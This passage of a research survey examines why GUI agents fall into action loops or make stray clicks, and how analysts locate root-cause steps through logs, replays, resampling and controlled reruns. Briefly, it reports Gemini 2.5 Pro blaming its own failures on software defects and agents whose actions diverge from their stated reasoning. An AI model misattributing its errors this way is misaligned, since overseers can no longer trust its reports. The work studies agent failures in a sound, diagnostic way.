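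It is less clear where the tendency comes from. Earlier experiments found that more repetition in the training text leads to more repetition in the output. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models by starting each from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly adding the most probable next token, given only the latest two. In all four sizes of Pythia, many starting pairs led to a single token that then repeated forever. None of the three sizes of GPT-Neo did this, although they had the same training text, so training text alone doesn't determine the outcome. But nine tokens of ordinary context changed the result substantially, so the test has little direct bearing on an agent with a long prompt.

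### Impasses and easy moves in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are particularly prone to loops. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 700 problems built to provoke loops, including long divisions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of these problems, compared with about 7 percent of problems from a mathematics competition. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 percent with extended reasoning turned on.

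Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Models without special training in reasoning repeated statements in fewer than 3 percent of cases, while the DeepSeek model did so in 45 percent. These loops typically began when the model couldn't solve the problem. It wrote phrases beginning with "But" or "Wait" and tried the same ideas in different words before repeating itself exactly. Once exact repetition started, the model predicted each next token with near certainty. Higher temperatures made loops rarer, but some persisted even at temperature 1.

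A GUI agent that writes out its reasoning before each action could fall into a similar pattern. It might give five slightly different reasons for clicking the same button, so that its reasoning seems to progress while its actions repeat.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *WAIT, WAIT, WAIT... WHY DO REASONING MODELS LOOP?*, trace loops to errors in learning. They tested models on competition problems and counted a response as a loop if a sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses with greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4 percent. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would not loop so much more often. The smaller model looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest.

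To explain how such errors produce loops, Pipis and colleagues consider a choice between a difficult step forward and an easy step back. Suppose the training examples go forward with probability 1 − p and return to the start with probability p. If the model can't tell which of n possible steps leads forward, the best it can learn is

P(each possible step forward) = (1 − p)/n

P(return to the start) = p

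With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each possible step forward has a probability of only 0.14, so greedy decoding always returns to the start, even though going forward was more than twice as likely as going back in the training examples.

The researchers trained a small model on artificial mazes with these values. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while choosing one of the five branches at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. When the training examples also included some wrong branches, a temperature of 1 raised success to 72 percent, but the model still took almost three times as many steps as one that had learned the examples perfectly.

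In a GUI, the easy step back could be Escape or the "back" button. The agent in the example log may have split its probability among several ways to replace the title, leaving Escape more likely than any one of them. This would explain why it keeps closing a field it has just opened. Testing the idea would require the model's probabilities at that step, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

Loops can also arise when every choice is easy. In the training examples for another maze, each branch was chosen at random from five, and the search started again after each dead end. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but it gave slightly higher probabilities to the same ones on each return. With greedy decoding, it kept entering the same dead ends and succeeded in 44 percent of cases, compared with about 99 percent with sampling. The second most probable branch also tended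 to stay the same between visits, even though the model never took its second choice, so the preference didn't come only from copying earlier moves.

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, as did Xu and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping across their models. The disagreement is smaller within a model family. In Duan and colleagues' results, the loop rate of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models falls from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion, while the rate of the Qwen3 models stays near 30 percent at every size. Larger models can therefore still loop, and the training method also seems to matter.

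### What agents learn from demonstrations

Many GUI agents learn partly by imitation. During training, the model sees a recorded demonstration up to a certain step and learns to predict the next action. This can lead to repetition in two ways.

The model may learn to predict the next action from the previous one. Suppose a person in a demonstration scrolls ten times through a list and then clicks a name. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts nine of the ten following actions correctly. Researchers call a model that relies on this shortcut a *copycat policy*. Each scroll in the demonstration reveals new names, but a copycat agent keeps scrolling even after it reaches the end of a list that doesn't contain the name.

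Tests on recorded demonstrations can hide this problem. Yang and colleagues point out that such tests give the model a correct history at every step, so it never has to deal with its own mistakes. *Less is More* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on recorded phone tasks. Adding the four previous actions to the input raised the rate of correct steps by 3.5 percent, and adding the matching screenshots raised it by another 3.0 percent. The model may have improved by tracking the task's progress better, by using the copycat shortcut, or both. A live test in which the previous action had failed would help separate these explanations.

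The copycat explanation fits repeated scrolling and key presses better than repeated clicks. People rarely keep clicking a button that does nothing in a demonstration, so repeating the last click would usually be a poor prediction. The explanation fits the cycle of double-clicks and Escapes in the example log even less well.

Demonstrations also contain few failures. If the people who recorded them always edited a title successfully by double-clicking it, the model has had no examples of trying a different method after a double-click fails. When its own double-click fails, the screen again looks like the start of a demonstration, so the model double-clicks again. An agent with a 2 percent chance of a mistake per step has a 33 percent chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps, so it often reaches situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

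Yang and colleagues found that UI-R1-E-3B didn't complete a single task because it never declared one finished, even when it had done everything else correctly. They relate this to a lack of training examples of that action. This gap could also cause pointless actions after a task is done, since an agent that can't stop has to do something with its remaining steps.

Agents that practise in live applications through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, do encounter their own failures. This should help, but the evidence from text models is mixed. Pipis and colleagues found about as many loops in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had received a small amount of reinforcement learning, as in the version without it. Duan and colleagues also found similar rates, about 42 and 41 percent. Both versions were trained on text problems, so longer practice on real screens might work better.

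### What sampling noise can explain about unmotivated actions

Copying can't explain a right-click that appears nowhere earlier in the log. Sampling noise is a more plausible explanation for a single stray action. If a model gives irrelevant actions a combined probability of 0.5 percent at each step, a 50-step run has a 22 percent chance of including at least one. In Pipis and colleagues' artificial mazes, the model occasionally chose nonexistent moves at very high sampling temperatures.

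In a GUI, one unlikely token can change an action completely. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a model may produce a 3 instead of an 8 and click at (300, 200) instead of (800, 200), possibly on an empty part of the window. One different token can also turn a double-click into a right-click. In both cases, the reasoning before the action would still describe the intended action, a mismatch that the next section discusses. If the unlikely token appears earlier, in the reasoning itself, the rest of the reasoning may justify the strange action, which then no longer counts as unmotivated.

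Sampling noise can't explain a stray action under greedy decoding. It is also a poor explanation if the same action appears at the same point in most reruns, because that means the model gives it a high probability. And it rarely explains several stray actions close together. If the chance of a stray action is 0.5 percent per step, the chance of two or more in 20 steps is about 0.5 percent. At 5 percent per step, it is 26 percent. The right-click and the scroll in the example log could therefore both be noise only if the model gave such actions a fairly high probability.

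The timing of the right-click is also unusual. It comes after four rounds of double-clicks and Escapes, when the text experiments suggest the model should be more likely to continue the repetition than before. A deliberate attempt to find another command fits this timing better, but the agent's reasoning doesn't mention one.

One stray action can start a longer detour, such as Claude's to the photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Once an agent has opened the wrong window, its next screenshot shows that window, and sensible reactions to it can lead the agent further from the task.

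## Why the log alone does not show the cause

A log contains screenshots, the agent's stated reasoning and its actions. Many of the causes in the last two sections lie outside the log, in the application's hidden state, the harness, or the probabilities the model computes before each action. Two runs can therefore go wrong for different reasons and leave identical logs.

### Four explanations of one log

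In the 20-step example log, the agent has to change a slide title from "Draft" to "Final", but it keeps double-clicking the title and pressing Escape. If its stated reasoning before each double-click is "I need to edit the title" and it gives no reasoning for pressing Escape, at least four explanations fit the log.

The model may miss the text cursor, take the open title to be closed, and press Escape before it tries again.

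The typing may fail because the field lacks keyboard focus. The example log contains no typing, so this explanation works only if the log omits it. Suppose the model responds to the screenshot of the closed title with two actions, a double-click and the text "Final", and the harness executes both but logs only the first. If the harness sends the text before the field is ready, the characters are lost. The next screenshot shows an open field that still contains "Draft", so the model presses Escape to start over. Escape closes the field, so it must have focus by then.

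The model may copy its own history. The first Escape could be an unlucky sample. After two rounds, a four-step history window contains only double-clicks and Escapes, and the model continues the pattern.

The harness may press Escape whenever a menu or text field is open, to get a clean screenshot, and log the keystroke as a step. The model would then see a closed title every time and double-click it again. This would also explain the Escape at step 12, after the right-click opened a menu. In that case, the model would have chosen only 12 of the 20 actions.

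An analyst who can look beyond the log has a better chance of separating these explanations.

| Explanation | Further observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model misses the cursor | The application reports that the title is in edit mode, while the model's full response describes it as closed |
| The typing fails for lack of focus | The full response contains text to type, and a record of keyboard focus shows that the field was not yet active |
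| The model copies its history | The model's probability for Escape rises with every round, although the screen looks the same each time |
| The harness adds the Escape | The model's full responses contain no Escape |

The full responses are the easiest of these records to keep, and they are relevant to three of the four explanations. The model's probabilities are harder to get, and a commercial provider may not disclose them. Even a rising probability would only suggest copying. Mahaut and Franzon found this pattern in small text models whose prompts already contained a repeated passage, but it may look different in a model that also receives screenshots.

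The explanations can also combine. The model might miss the cursor twice and then continue because its history is full of Escapes. In that case, one cause starts the loop and another keeps it going. A larger text cursor would have prevented the loop but might not stop it once it had started.

Bayes' rule shows how much a log can contribute. For two explanations A and B,

P(A | log) / P(B | log) = [P(log | A) / P(log | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

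The last fraction is the odds of A against B before anyone reads the log. The fraction before it is how often A would produce this log divided by how often B would. If both would produce it equally often, that fraction is 1 and reading the log doesn't change the odds.

Suppose an analyst who knows the agent well considers a missed cursor twice as likely as copying. If both would produce the repeated double-clicks and Escapes equally often, the odds stay at 2 to 1. But the agent interrupts the cycle at steps 11 to 14, and copying makes an interruption less likely. If such a break occurs in three in ten loops with a missed cursor and one in ten with copying, the odds rise to 6 to 1. The log is then useful evidence, but its strength depends on rates the analyst would have to guess.

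Sometimes a log can exclude an explanation entirely, as the opening title excludes a missed click. The difficulty lies with the explanations that remain.

### What a fuller log adds

Some of the missing information is easy to record. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from two systems of cooperating agents and one coding agent. For every step, they recorded the acting component's complete input and its output. They asked an AI model to find the step that decided each failure.

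The model found the right step in 28 percent of runs with the full log and 16 percent without the inputs and the description of the system. Both times, it also had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. The researchers also examined *Who&When*, an older dataset of 184 failures whose logs contain only outputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21 percent of cases.

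A similar gap can occur in a GUI agent's log. Someone who opens the example log sees all 20 screenshots and may assume the model had them all as input. But if the history window held only four screenshots, the model at step 15 no longer had those from the first rounds of double-clicks. A log that records the exact input at each step prevents this mistake.

Screenshots matter even for the simpler question of whether the agent failed. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from 150 logs, their two AI judges changed 12 and 13 verdicts. One judge had found 14 correct solutions that the benchmark had wrongly rejected, but found only eight without screenshots. The other's count fell from ten to six.

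Still, Chen and colleagues' model missed the decisive step in most runs even with the full log, partly because a run often goes wrong somewhere other than its most conspicuous part.

### The visible loop and the root-cause step

A loop may begin long after the mistake that led to it. The *root-cause step* is the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. An analyst usually looks for it by working backwards from the visible failure.

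*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent had to create a line chart but produced one with only points. The root cause was at step 21, where the agent's reasoning treated the chart type "Points and Lines" as selected, although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The later steps carried out a reasonable plan based on this misreading, so someone who looked for the error in the finished chart or the last few actions would not find it.

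An early error can also be mistaken for the cause of a failure. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run in which several agents had to read research papers. *Who&When* attributes the failure to step 3, because the web-browsing agent couldn't reliably open the documents. But the coordinating agent detected the problem and passed the work to a file-handling agent, which downloaded a paper to one location and then, at step 33, tried to open a nonexistent file at another. The run never recovered from that error, so *AGENTRX* places the root cause at step 33.

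Their reading is convincing, but it depends on how one defines a root cause. If the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, the coordinating agent might never have needed the file agent, and the run might have succeeded. Barke and colleagues don't count step 3 as the root cause because they look for the earliest failure from which the agents don't recover. Their definition is more useful to a developer here, since the system could already cope with an unreliable browser.

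The first error in a click log may have no part in a later loop. For example, an agent may miss a button, reach the command through a menu instead, and get stuck in a dialog window 20 steps later for an unrelated reason.

The choice of definition matters especially for loops because each round can undo the damage of the previous one. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. In *LongRCA Bench*, a collection of long failed runs, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest decisive error still unrepaired at the end. These definitions can lead to different steps in the example log.

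| Definition of the decisive step | Step in the example log |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed | Step 4, the first Escape |
| Earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable | Step 16, the Escape after which too few steps remain |
| Earliest decisive error that remains unrepaired | Step 4 or step 16, depending on whether reopening the title counts as a repair |

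Two annotators who agree completely about what happened could still choose steps 12 apart. Step 4 is probably the most useful for preventing the loop, because it shows the first wrong action, before repetitions fill the history. Step 16 is more relevant to deciding when a program should have intervened.

Repetition also increases the number of steps that could be the cause. In another run from Barke and colleagues' dataset, the annotators marked 22 separate failures. Eight of them have the same description: the browsing agent did not get the information for the required date. The repetition is obvious, but it is much harder to choose which of these similar steps was decisive.

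### How far annotators agree

Three of these studies measured how often people who read the same failed run chose the same step. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The other two give the percentage of exact matches, so their figures aren't on the same scale as alpha.

| Study | Length of the runs | Agreement on the exact step | Agreement on a broader label |
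|---|---|---|---|
| *CUADebug* | At most 50 steps in most runs | 85.8% | 94.6% (category of error) |
| Chen and colleagues | About 20 and 29 model calls on average in the two multi-agent systems | 0.64 (alpha) | 0.72 (responsible component) |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 156 steps on average | 40.3% | 66.1% (responsible role) |

The length of the runs probably explains part of the gap between 85.8 and 40.3 percent. A longer log contains more steps that could plausibly be decisive. In *LongRCA Bench*, the agent typically continued for another 48 steps after the annotated error, and in 28.4 percent of runs it continued for more than 100.

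When the annotators of *LongRCA Bench* disagreed, they usually chose steps that were far apart. Half of the pairs chose steps within five of each other, 38.1 percent chose steps more than 20 apart, and only about 12 percent fell in between. The large distances suggest that the annotators often had different explanations of the failure, rather than mostly agreeing on the error and differing only on exactly where it began.

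The annotators also had different preparation. In *CUADebug*, six members of the research team received a briefing on the categories and on the difference between a symptom and its cause. They could see an AI model's diagnosis while they worked, which may have made two annotators more likely to agree. The study's automatic results matched the final human choice of step in less than a third of the main group of runs, so if the diagnoses they saw were about as accurate, the annotators can't simply have accepted them. In *LongRCA Bench*, the annotators were 22 computer science students who first practised on 100 runs. They received AI-written summaries of the events that contained no judgement about the cause.

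The tasks differ too. All the runs in *CUADebug* come from OSWorld, where each step has a screenshot before and after the action. In *LongRCA Bench*, only 177 of the 1,140 runs are web tasks, and the rest include travel planning, programming and work in a terminal. Errors there can spread through messages between agents. In one travel plan, an agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected another part of the budget but not this mistake. Annotators might disagree about whether to blame the agent that recorded the price or the one that failed to notice the error.

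Chen and colleagues' definition attributes a failure to a missed check, not to the original error, if a later component was responsible for checking the result and the check could still have prevented the run from failing. Annotators must therefore decide what each component should have done as well as what it did.

People agree more easily on the type of error. In Barke and colleagues' study, three annotators independently classified 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. But the study's nine categories are broad, and knowing the correct one may not be enough to repair the agent. If an agent misinterpreted an output, for example, the screenshot may have been late or the model may have overlooked a change.

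### Why agreement does not prove causation

High agreement among annotators shows that they interpret the log in the same way, but they could all be wrong because they work from the same incomplete record. If the harness in the example adds the Escape, the log contains nothing to suggest it, so three careful annotators might all wrongly conclude that the agent misjudged the screen at step 4.

Timing faults may be especially easy to miss. *CUADebug* includes a category for valid actions that fail because of the environment's response time, but none of the 204 runs received that label. Such faults may be rare in OSWorld, but an annotator could also easily blame the agent for them, because a screenshot taken too early makes a successful click look like a failed one.

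The final labels can also look more certain than the evidence behind them. In *CUADebug*, the two annotators discussed every disagreement and settled on one answer. *LongRCA Bench* had experts review disagreements and excluded 60 of the 1,200 runs reviewed, for reasons that included ambiguity they couldn't resolve. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but someone trying to explain a particular run can't exclude it because its log is ambiguous.

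*CUADebug* tested whether its human diagnoses were useful. The researchers restarted 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet just before the step that annotators had marked as the root cause. The agent completed 14 percent of the tasks with only its action history, and 32 percent with the human diagnosis and suggested correction.

This suggests that the diagnoses contain useful information, but the agent with the human diagnosis also received extra descriptions of the screen, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole improvement. The diagnoses were not necessarily wrong in the remaining 68 percent, because an agent can correct one error and then make another serious one, as happened in 46 runs with the human diagnosis.

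### How accurate automatic diagnosis is

The automatic system in *CUADebug* chooses steps to inspect one at a time, and for each it receives the action, the agent's reasoning, and the screenshots before and after. When it finds a probable root cause, it reports the step, the type of error and a correction. The researchers tested it with three models on the 144 runs by Claude.

| Measure | Result, depending on the model |
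|---|---|
| Exact root-cause step | 25.0–29.2% |
| Within two steps of the root cause | 45.1–47.9% |
| Correct category out of five | 53.5–61.1% |
| Exact step and correct detailed type of error | 14.6–19.4% |

The annotators classified 76 of these 144 runs as failures of reasoning and control, so a program that gave every run this label without reading the log would get the category right 52.8 percent of the time. Depending on the model, the automatic system does only one to eight percentage points better.

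Accuracy on *LongRCA Bench* is similarly low. The paper proposes a method that summarises the log in segments, selects candidate steps, and then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. It found the exact step in 24.1 percent of runs, compared with 13.2 percent for the best of five existing methods. It identified the responsible role in 51.1 percent of runs, while always choosing the most common role for each type of task would have been right in 40.3 percent.

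In at least some systems, automatic diagnosis is better at finding errors near the end of a run. Chen and colleagues tested it on Magentic-One, in which one agent coordinates several specialists. Accuracy was 8 percent when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52 percent when it came in the last third. Early errors in such a system may have no visible effects for a long time, whereas late ones often leave an error message or a contradiction nearby.

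Barke and colleagues describe a run in which a late symptom misled the diagnosis. The coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and built its plan on that assumption. At step 51, a content filter blocked a request. Their automatic system classified the run as a case of a safety rule stopping the agent, although the real mistake was the false belief about the PDF. A long loop at the end of a GUI run could be misdiagnosed in the same way, because its many steps are evidence that something is wrong but reveal little about how it began.

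### One loop under several labels

Published lists of error types can make the cause of a loop seem more certain than it is. Dong and colleagues adapted an earlier list for teams of agents, splitting its single category for repeated steps in two. Repetition counts as *failed replanning* if the agent can't come up with another strategy, and as *ignored feedback* if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. They describe the difference as "causal rather than visual".

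*CUADebug* has 30 detailed error types but none specifically for loops. An annotator might file the example log under any of several types, depending on the explanation. The table gives the most likely labels.

| Explanation of the example log | Dong and colleagues | *CUADebug* |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the cursor | Ignored feedback | Overlooked information on the screen |
| The typing fails for lack of focus | Ignored feedback | Wrong method of text entry, or a timing fault |
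| The model copies its history | Failed replanning | Redundant strategy |
| The harness adds the Escape | Broken task, not a failure of the agent | External fault |

Even these assignments require reading the categories somewhat loosely. Dong and colleagues' category of ignored feedback covers actions that don't change the state, but in the example each double-click changes the state and each Escape changes it back.

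An annotator must decide what caused the loop before choosing between these labels. The 36 runs that Dong and colleagues place under ignored feedback therefore reflect judgements about the cause. The labels are informative if those judgements are good, but they can't serve as independent evidence that agents loop because they ignore feedback. The researchers left eight of the 122 genuine failures uncategorised because the evidence didn't distinguish between the possibilities.

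A list of categories can also depend on the order in which someone reads the logs. In another *CUADebug* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro built its own list from failed runs, one run at a time. After each run, it could add, refine, split or merge categories. The researchers repeated this with four random orders, and no two of the resulting lists had a detailed category with the same name. The only list that covered all 144 runs had 40 categories at the end and was still growing.

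The disagreement was partly about names. When another AI model translated the lists into the human categories, each list covered 15 to 28 percent of those categories, and all four together covered about 40 percent. It therefore helps to read both definitions before comparing the share of "planning errors" in two studies.

### What the stated reasoning adds

The reasoning the model writes just before an action can help identify the cause when the rest of the log provides a check, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. In the chart example, the reasoning mentions one chart type and the screenshot shows another, so a misread screen is a good explanation. Without the reasoning, it would be an equally good explanation that the agent forgot to choose a chart type.

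But the reasoning doesn't always match the action. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question before carrying out, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk. In their qualitative analysis, they describe a "thought-action disconnect", in which the agent's actions diverge from its reasoning. *CUADebug*'s annotators identified a mismatch between the action and the stated plan as the root cause in nine of the 204 runs, which gives a rough estimate of how often this causes a failure. The count leaves out mismatches that did no lasting harm.

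Such a mismatch can have several causes. The agent in the Zillow run probably clicked in the corner because it had no action for waiting, but an unlikely token in the coordinates could produce a similar stray click. The analyst needs the list of permitted actions or the model's probabilities to tell these two causes apart.

An agent's reasoning can also match its action and still be wrong about the cause of a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed its failures in the AI Village games to software defects, so an analyst who relied on its explanation would have looked for the cause in the software. Its performance improved temporarily after the organisers told it to blame itself, which supports their diagnosis that the mistakes were its own.

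Agents also make the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues found that they tend to blame their own clicks when a control is broken. An agent's statement that the button is broken, or that it must have missed the button, is therefore weak evidence. The agent bases its explanation on the same screenshots the analyst has, and it can't see keyboard focus or a keystroke added by the harness any better than the analyst can.

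Even accurate reasoning can fail to separate two causes. One of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks asks for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed, and agents scroll endlessly to find it. Their reasoning might read "I should keep looking" at every step, but an agent that merely repeats its previous action could write the same sentence while searching for a video that does exist. In this case, the impossible request is better evidence of the cause than the reasoning.

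In the example log, more informative reasoning would narrow the possible causes, but not to one. Suppose the agent writes "The title did not open" before each Escape. The screenshots would then help show whether the agent misread the screen or was shown an outdated one. But by the fourth round, the log already contains that sentence three times, and any copies inside the history window could lead the model to write it again regardless of what the screen shows.

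## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the task with one change

An analyst with several explanations left can rerun part of the task with one thing changed. If the loop disappears when the harness waits longer before each screenshot, taking screenshots too early probably contributed to it. A fault in the application or the harness can distort every test that involves the model, so it makes sense to test those two first, without the model.

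### Replaying the actions

In a *replay*, the analyst restores the test computer to a known state and sends the recorded clicks and keystrokes again with their original pauses, without calling the model. The analyst then compares the new screenshots with those in the log. Without the pauses, the replay program can send a click before the application has responded to the previous one, which is less likely in the original run because a model usually takes several seconds to answer.

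If every replay matches the log, the application responds consistently, and the analyst still has to find out why the model or the harness issued these actions. If a click works in one replay and fails in the next, the analyst has to find the source of that variation first. It also helps to replay only the actions in the model's full responses. Any other keystroke that appears during that replay must come from the harness.

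Successful runs often fail when replayed. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs by five models on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. They waited ten seconds after every action and kept a run only if three replays in a row completed the task. Of the runs, 64.4 percent passed, ranging from 18 percent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld to 85 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Windows.

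During a replay, the analyst can record which control has keyboard focus and which events the application receives, since screenshots leave these out. If the application reports a click on the wrong control, the coordinates are probably wrong. If the right control receives the click and nothing happens, the control may be broken. If no event arrives, the harness or the operating system lost the input. A video of the screen can also show changes that happen after the harness has taken its screenshot. The same recordings are useful when the model runs again, because focus may differ between a replay and the original run.

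### Changing what the model sees or does

The next test is to lengthen the wait before each screenshot, for example from one second to ten. If the loop stops, the model was probably reacting to outdated screenshots. If the loop continues even though the video shows the screen had settled, outdated screenshots are an unlikely cause.

To test for grounding errors, the analyst replaces the model's coordinates with the exact position of the control it named. If the loop stops, the likely cause is that the model misjudged the control's position or that its coordinates were wrongly scaled. If the loop continues, the cause is something else, perhaps a control that doesn't respond.

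The analyst can also add a sentence to the model's input describing the true state, such as "The title is open for editing and has keyboard focus." If the model then types the new title, it was able to do the task but had overlooked the state or hadn't been shown it. If it keeps pressing Escape, something else is causing the behavior.

To test whether the model is copying its own earlier actions, the analyst removes the repeated rounds from its input, or replaces them with a neutral summary, and keeps the current screenshot the same. If the loop stops, the earlier repetitions probably encouraged new ones. If the model repeats the action even with no history, the current screen and the task are enough to produce it.

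*Resampling* means generating the model's next action several times from the same state. If the looping action appears in 19 of 20 samples, chance is unlikely to explain the loop. If it appears in only four, the loop may have depended on chance, or the analyst may not have reproduced the original input exactly. The test also works for unmotivated actions, such as a stray right-click.

In the last test, the analyst returns the application to a state before the loop, cuts the history back to the same point, and lets the agent continue, repeating this several times. If the loop returns in most attempts, its cause was probably already present at that point. This test needs some randomness in the model's choices. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature of EvoCUA-32B from its default of 0 to 0.7, because at 0 the model would have repeated the same action each time they resumed a run.

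### The tests applied to the example log

The table applies these tests to the 20-step example log, in which the agent keeps opening and closing the slide title. It shows one possible result of each test and how that result would change the analyst's view.

| Test | Possible result | Cause supported | Cause weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only the double-clicks through the harness | The title closes after each one | The harness adds the Escape | The model chose the Escape |
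| Record focus and events during a new run | The letters of "Final" arrive before the field is active | Typing fails for lack of focus | The agent never tries to type |
| Wait ten seconds before each screenshot | The agent types "Final" and finishes | Late screenshot | The agent overlooks a visible cursor |
| Supply the exact position of the title | The loop continues | None in particular | Missed click |
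| State that the title is open | The agent types "Final" and finishes | Missed cursor or late screenshot | Copying as the only cause |
| Remove the earlier rounds before step 10 | The agent types "Final" and finishes | Copying | Missed cursor as the only cause |
| Resample at steps 4 and 10 | Escape is rare at step 4 and almost certain at step 10 | Copying after an unlucky start | A screen that misleads the agent equally each time |
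| Return to the state after step 2 and continue ten times | The agent loops nine times | A cause present from the start | An unlucky first Escape |

The exact coordinates are hardly worth testing, since every double-click already opens the title. Resampling the model's action at steps 4 and 10 is probably the most informative test for the effort. The screen looks the same at both steps, but the model's history contains repeated rounds only at step 10. If the model chooses Escape equally often at both, the repetition in its history isn't needed to explain that choice.

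The right-click at step 11 needs its own test. Resampling that step would show whether the right-click was a rare choice, and the model's full responses might show that the model was looking for another way to edit the title.

### Recovery that agents manage only when told

Bang and colleagues also studied whether agents can undo an error themselves. Their evaluation method, ReTRACE, starts with a successful run that passed the three replays and takes one of its intermediate states as the target. The researchers restore this state and instruct the same model to go off course on purpose. The model gets one step to do this in the short version and five in the long version. GPT-5.4 gets two steps in the short version because it tended to spend its first taking a screenshot. The researchers keep the case only if the benchmark scores the resulting state as a failure. The agent then has up to ten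 steps to get back to the target.

A matching screenshot isn't enough to show that the agent is back, because the hidden state may still differ. ReTRACE therefore requires two things:

recovered = (the screenshot matches the target) and (the remaining original actions complete the task)

The threshold for the screenshots is 0.99 on a standard measure of image similarity. To check the hidden state, the program replays the actions that followed the target in the successful run. If a text field looks right but lacks focus, the replayed text doesn't reach it and the task fails. This check misses hidden changes that don't affect those actions, but the task's success rarely depends on them. When only one of the two conditions was met, human judges agreed with the combined rule in 81.2 percent of cases.

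The researchers compared two ways of running the agent. In *implicit recovery*, the agent continued the task from the error. In *explicit recovery*, it received a screenshot of the target state and an instruction to restore it. The success rate was on average 17.86 percentage points higher with explicit recovery across the Linux and Windows tasks. On OSWorld, the agents rarely recovered without the instruction, as the table shows.

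| Model | At most 2 steps | At most 4 steps | At most 5 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can recover but seldom do so during ordinary work. The large gain from an instruction alone supports this, since an instruction can't teach a model to operate software. EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which have extra training on GUI tasks, gained much less. The researchers suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

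The low figures in the table probably exaggerate the problem. An agent counts as failing if it doesn't end in the target state, even if it repaired the error by another route or returned to the target and then continued with the task. This would explain why three of the five models score lower when they have more steps. The instruction also tells the agent that something is wrong, which it otherwise has to notice for itself. This is useful for investigating a loop, because if an agent escapes as soon as it learns the true state, more practice at clicking is unlikely to help.

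Restoring earlier states helped much less in complete runs, where an AI detector decided when something had gone wrong. Success on OSWorld rose from 70.3 to 71.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8 to 41.6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent for EvoCUA and from 17.3 to 15.7 percent for UI-TARS. Each setting was run only twice, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

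Returning only partly to an earlier state can cause new errors. In one case, the agent had to select some text and then align it. After the attempted recovery, the pointer was over the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled as if the list of fonts were still open. An analyst should therefore check that the restored state is correct before letting the agent continue.

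### Correcting one step and resuming the run

The most direct way to test whether a suspected step caused a failure is to replace it with a correct one and let the agent continue. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) did this in *TrajAudit* with coding agents, which edit and test software through typed commands. Annotators had marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed runs. For 30 of these runs, chosen at random, they wrote a corrected version of the marked step without looking at the reference solution. The agent then resumed from the corrected step, with all earlier steps and settings unchanged, and completed the task in all 30 runs.

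Wang and colleagues say this shows that the marked step probably lies on a causal path to the failure, but doesn't prove it was the only cause. Correcting a later step might have worked too. There was also no comparison group in which the agent resumed from the same point without a correction, so some runs might have succeeded anyway.

An experiment by Bang and colleagues shows why such a comparison matters. They took 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA, used an AI model to mark where each first went wrong, and let the agent continue five times from several earlier points. Continuing from just before the error worked better than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. But continuing from a randomly chosen earlier step also worked better than restarting. So if a run succeeds after returning to step 12, that is weak evidence that step 13 caused the original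 failure.

The perfect result in *TrajAudit* also depends on which runs the researchers kept. They started with 500 runs and removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests, then those that failed more than one test. The agents in the remaining runs had often come close to a solution, which may partly explain why they did so much better than the GUI agents that *CUADebug* restarted with a human diagnosis.

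### Changing the website in a controlled way

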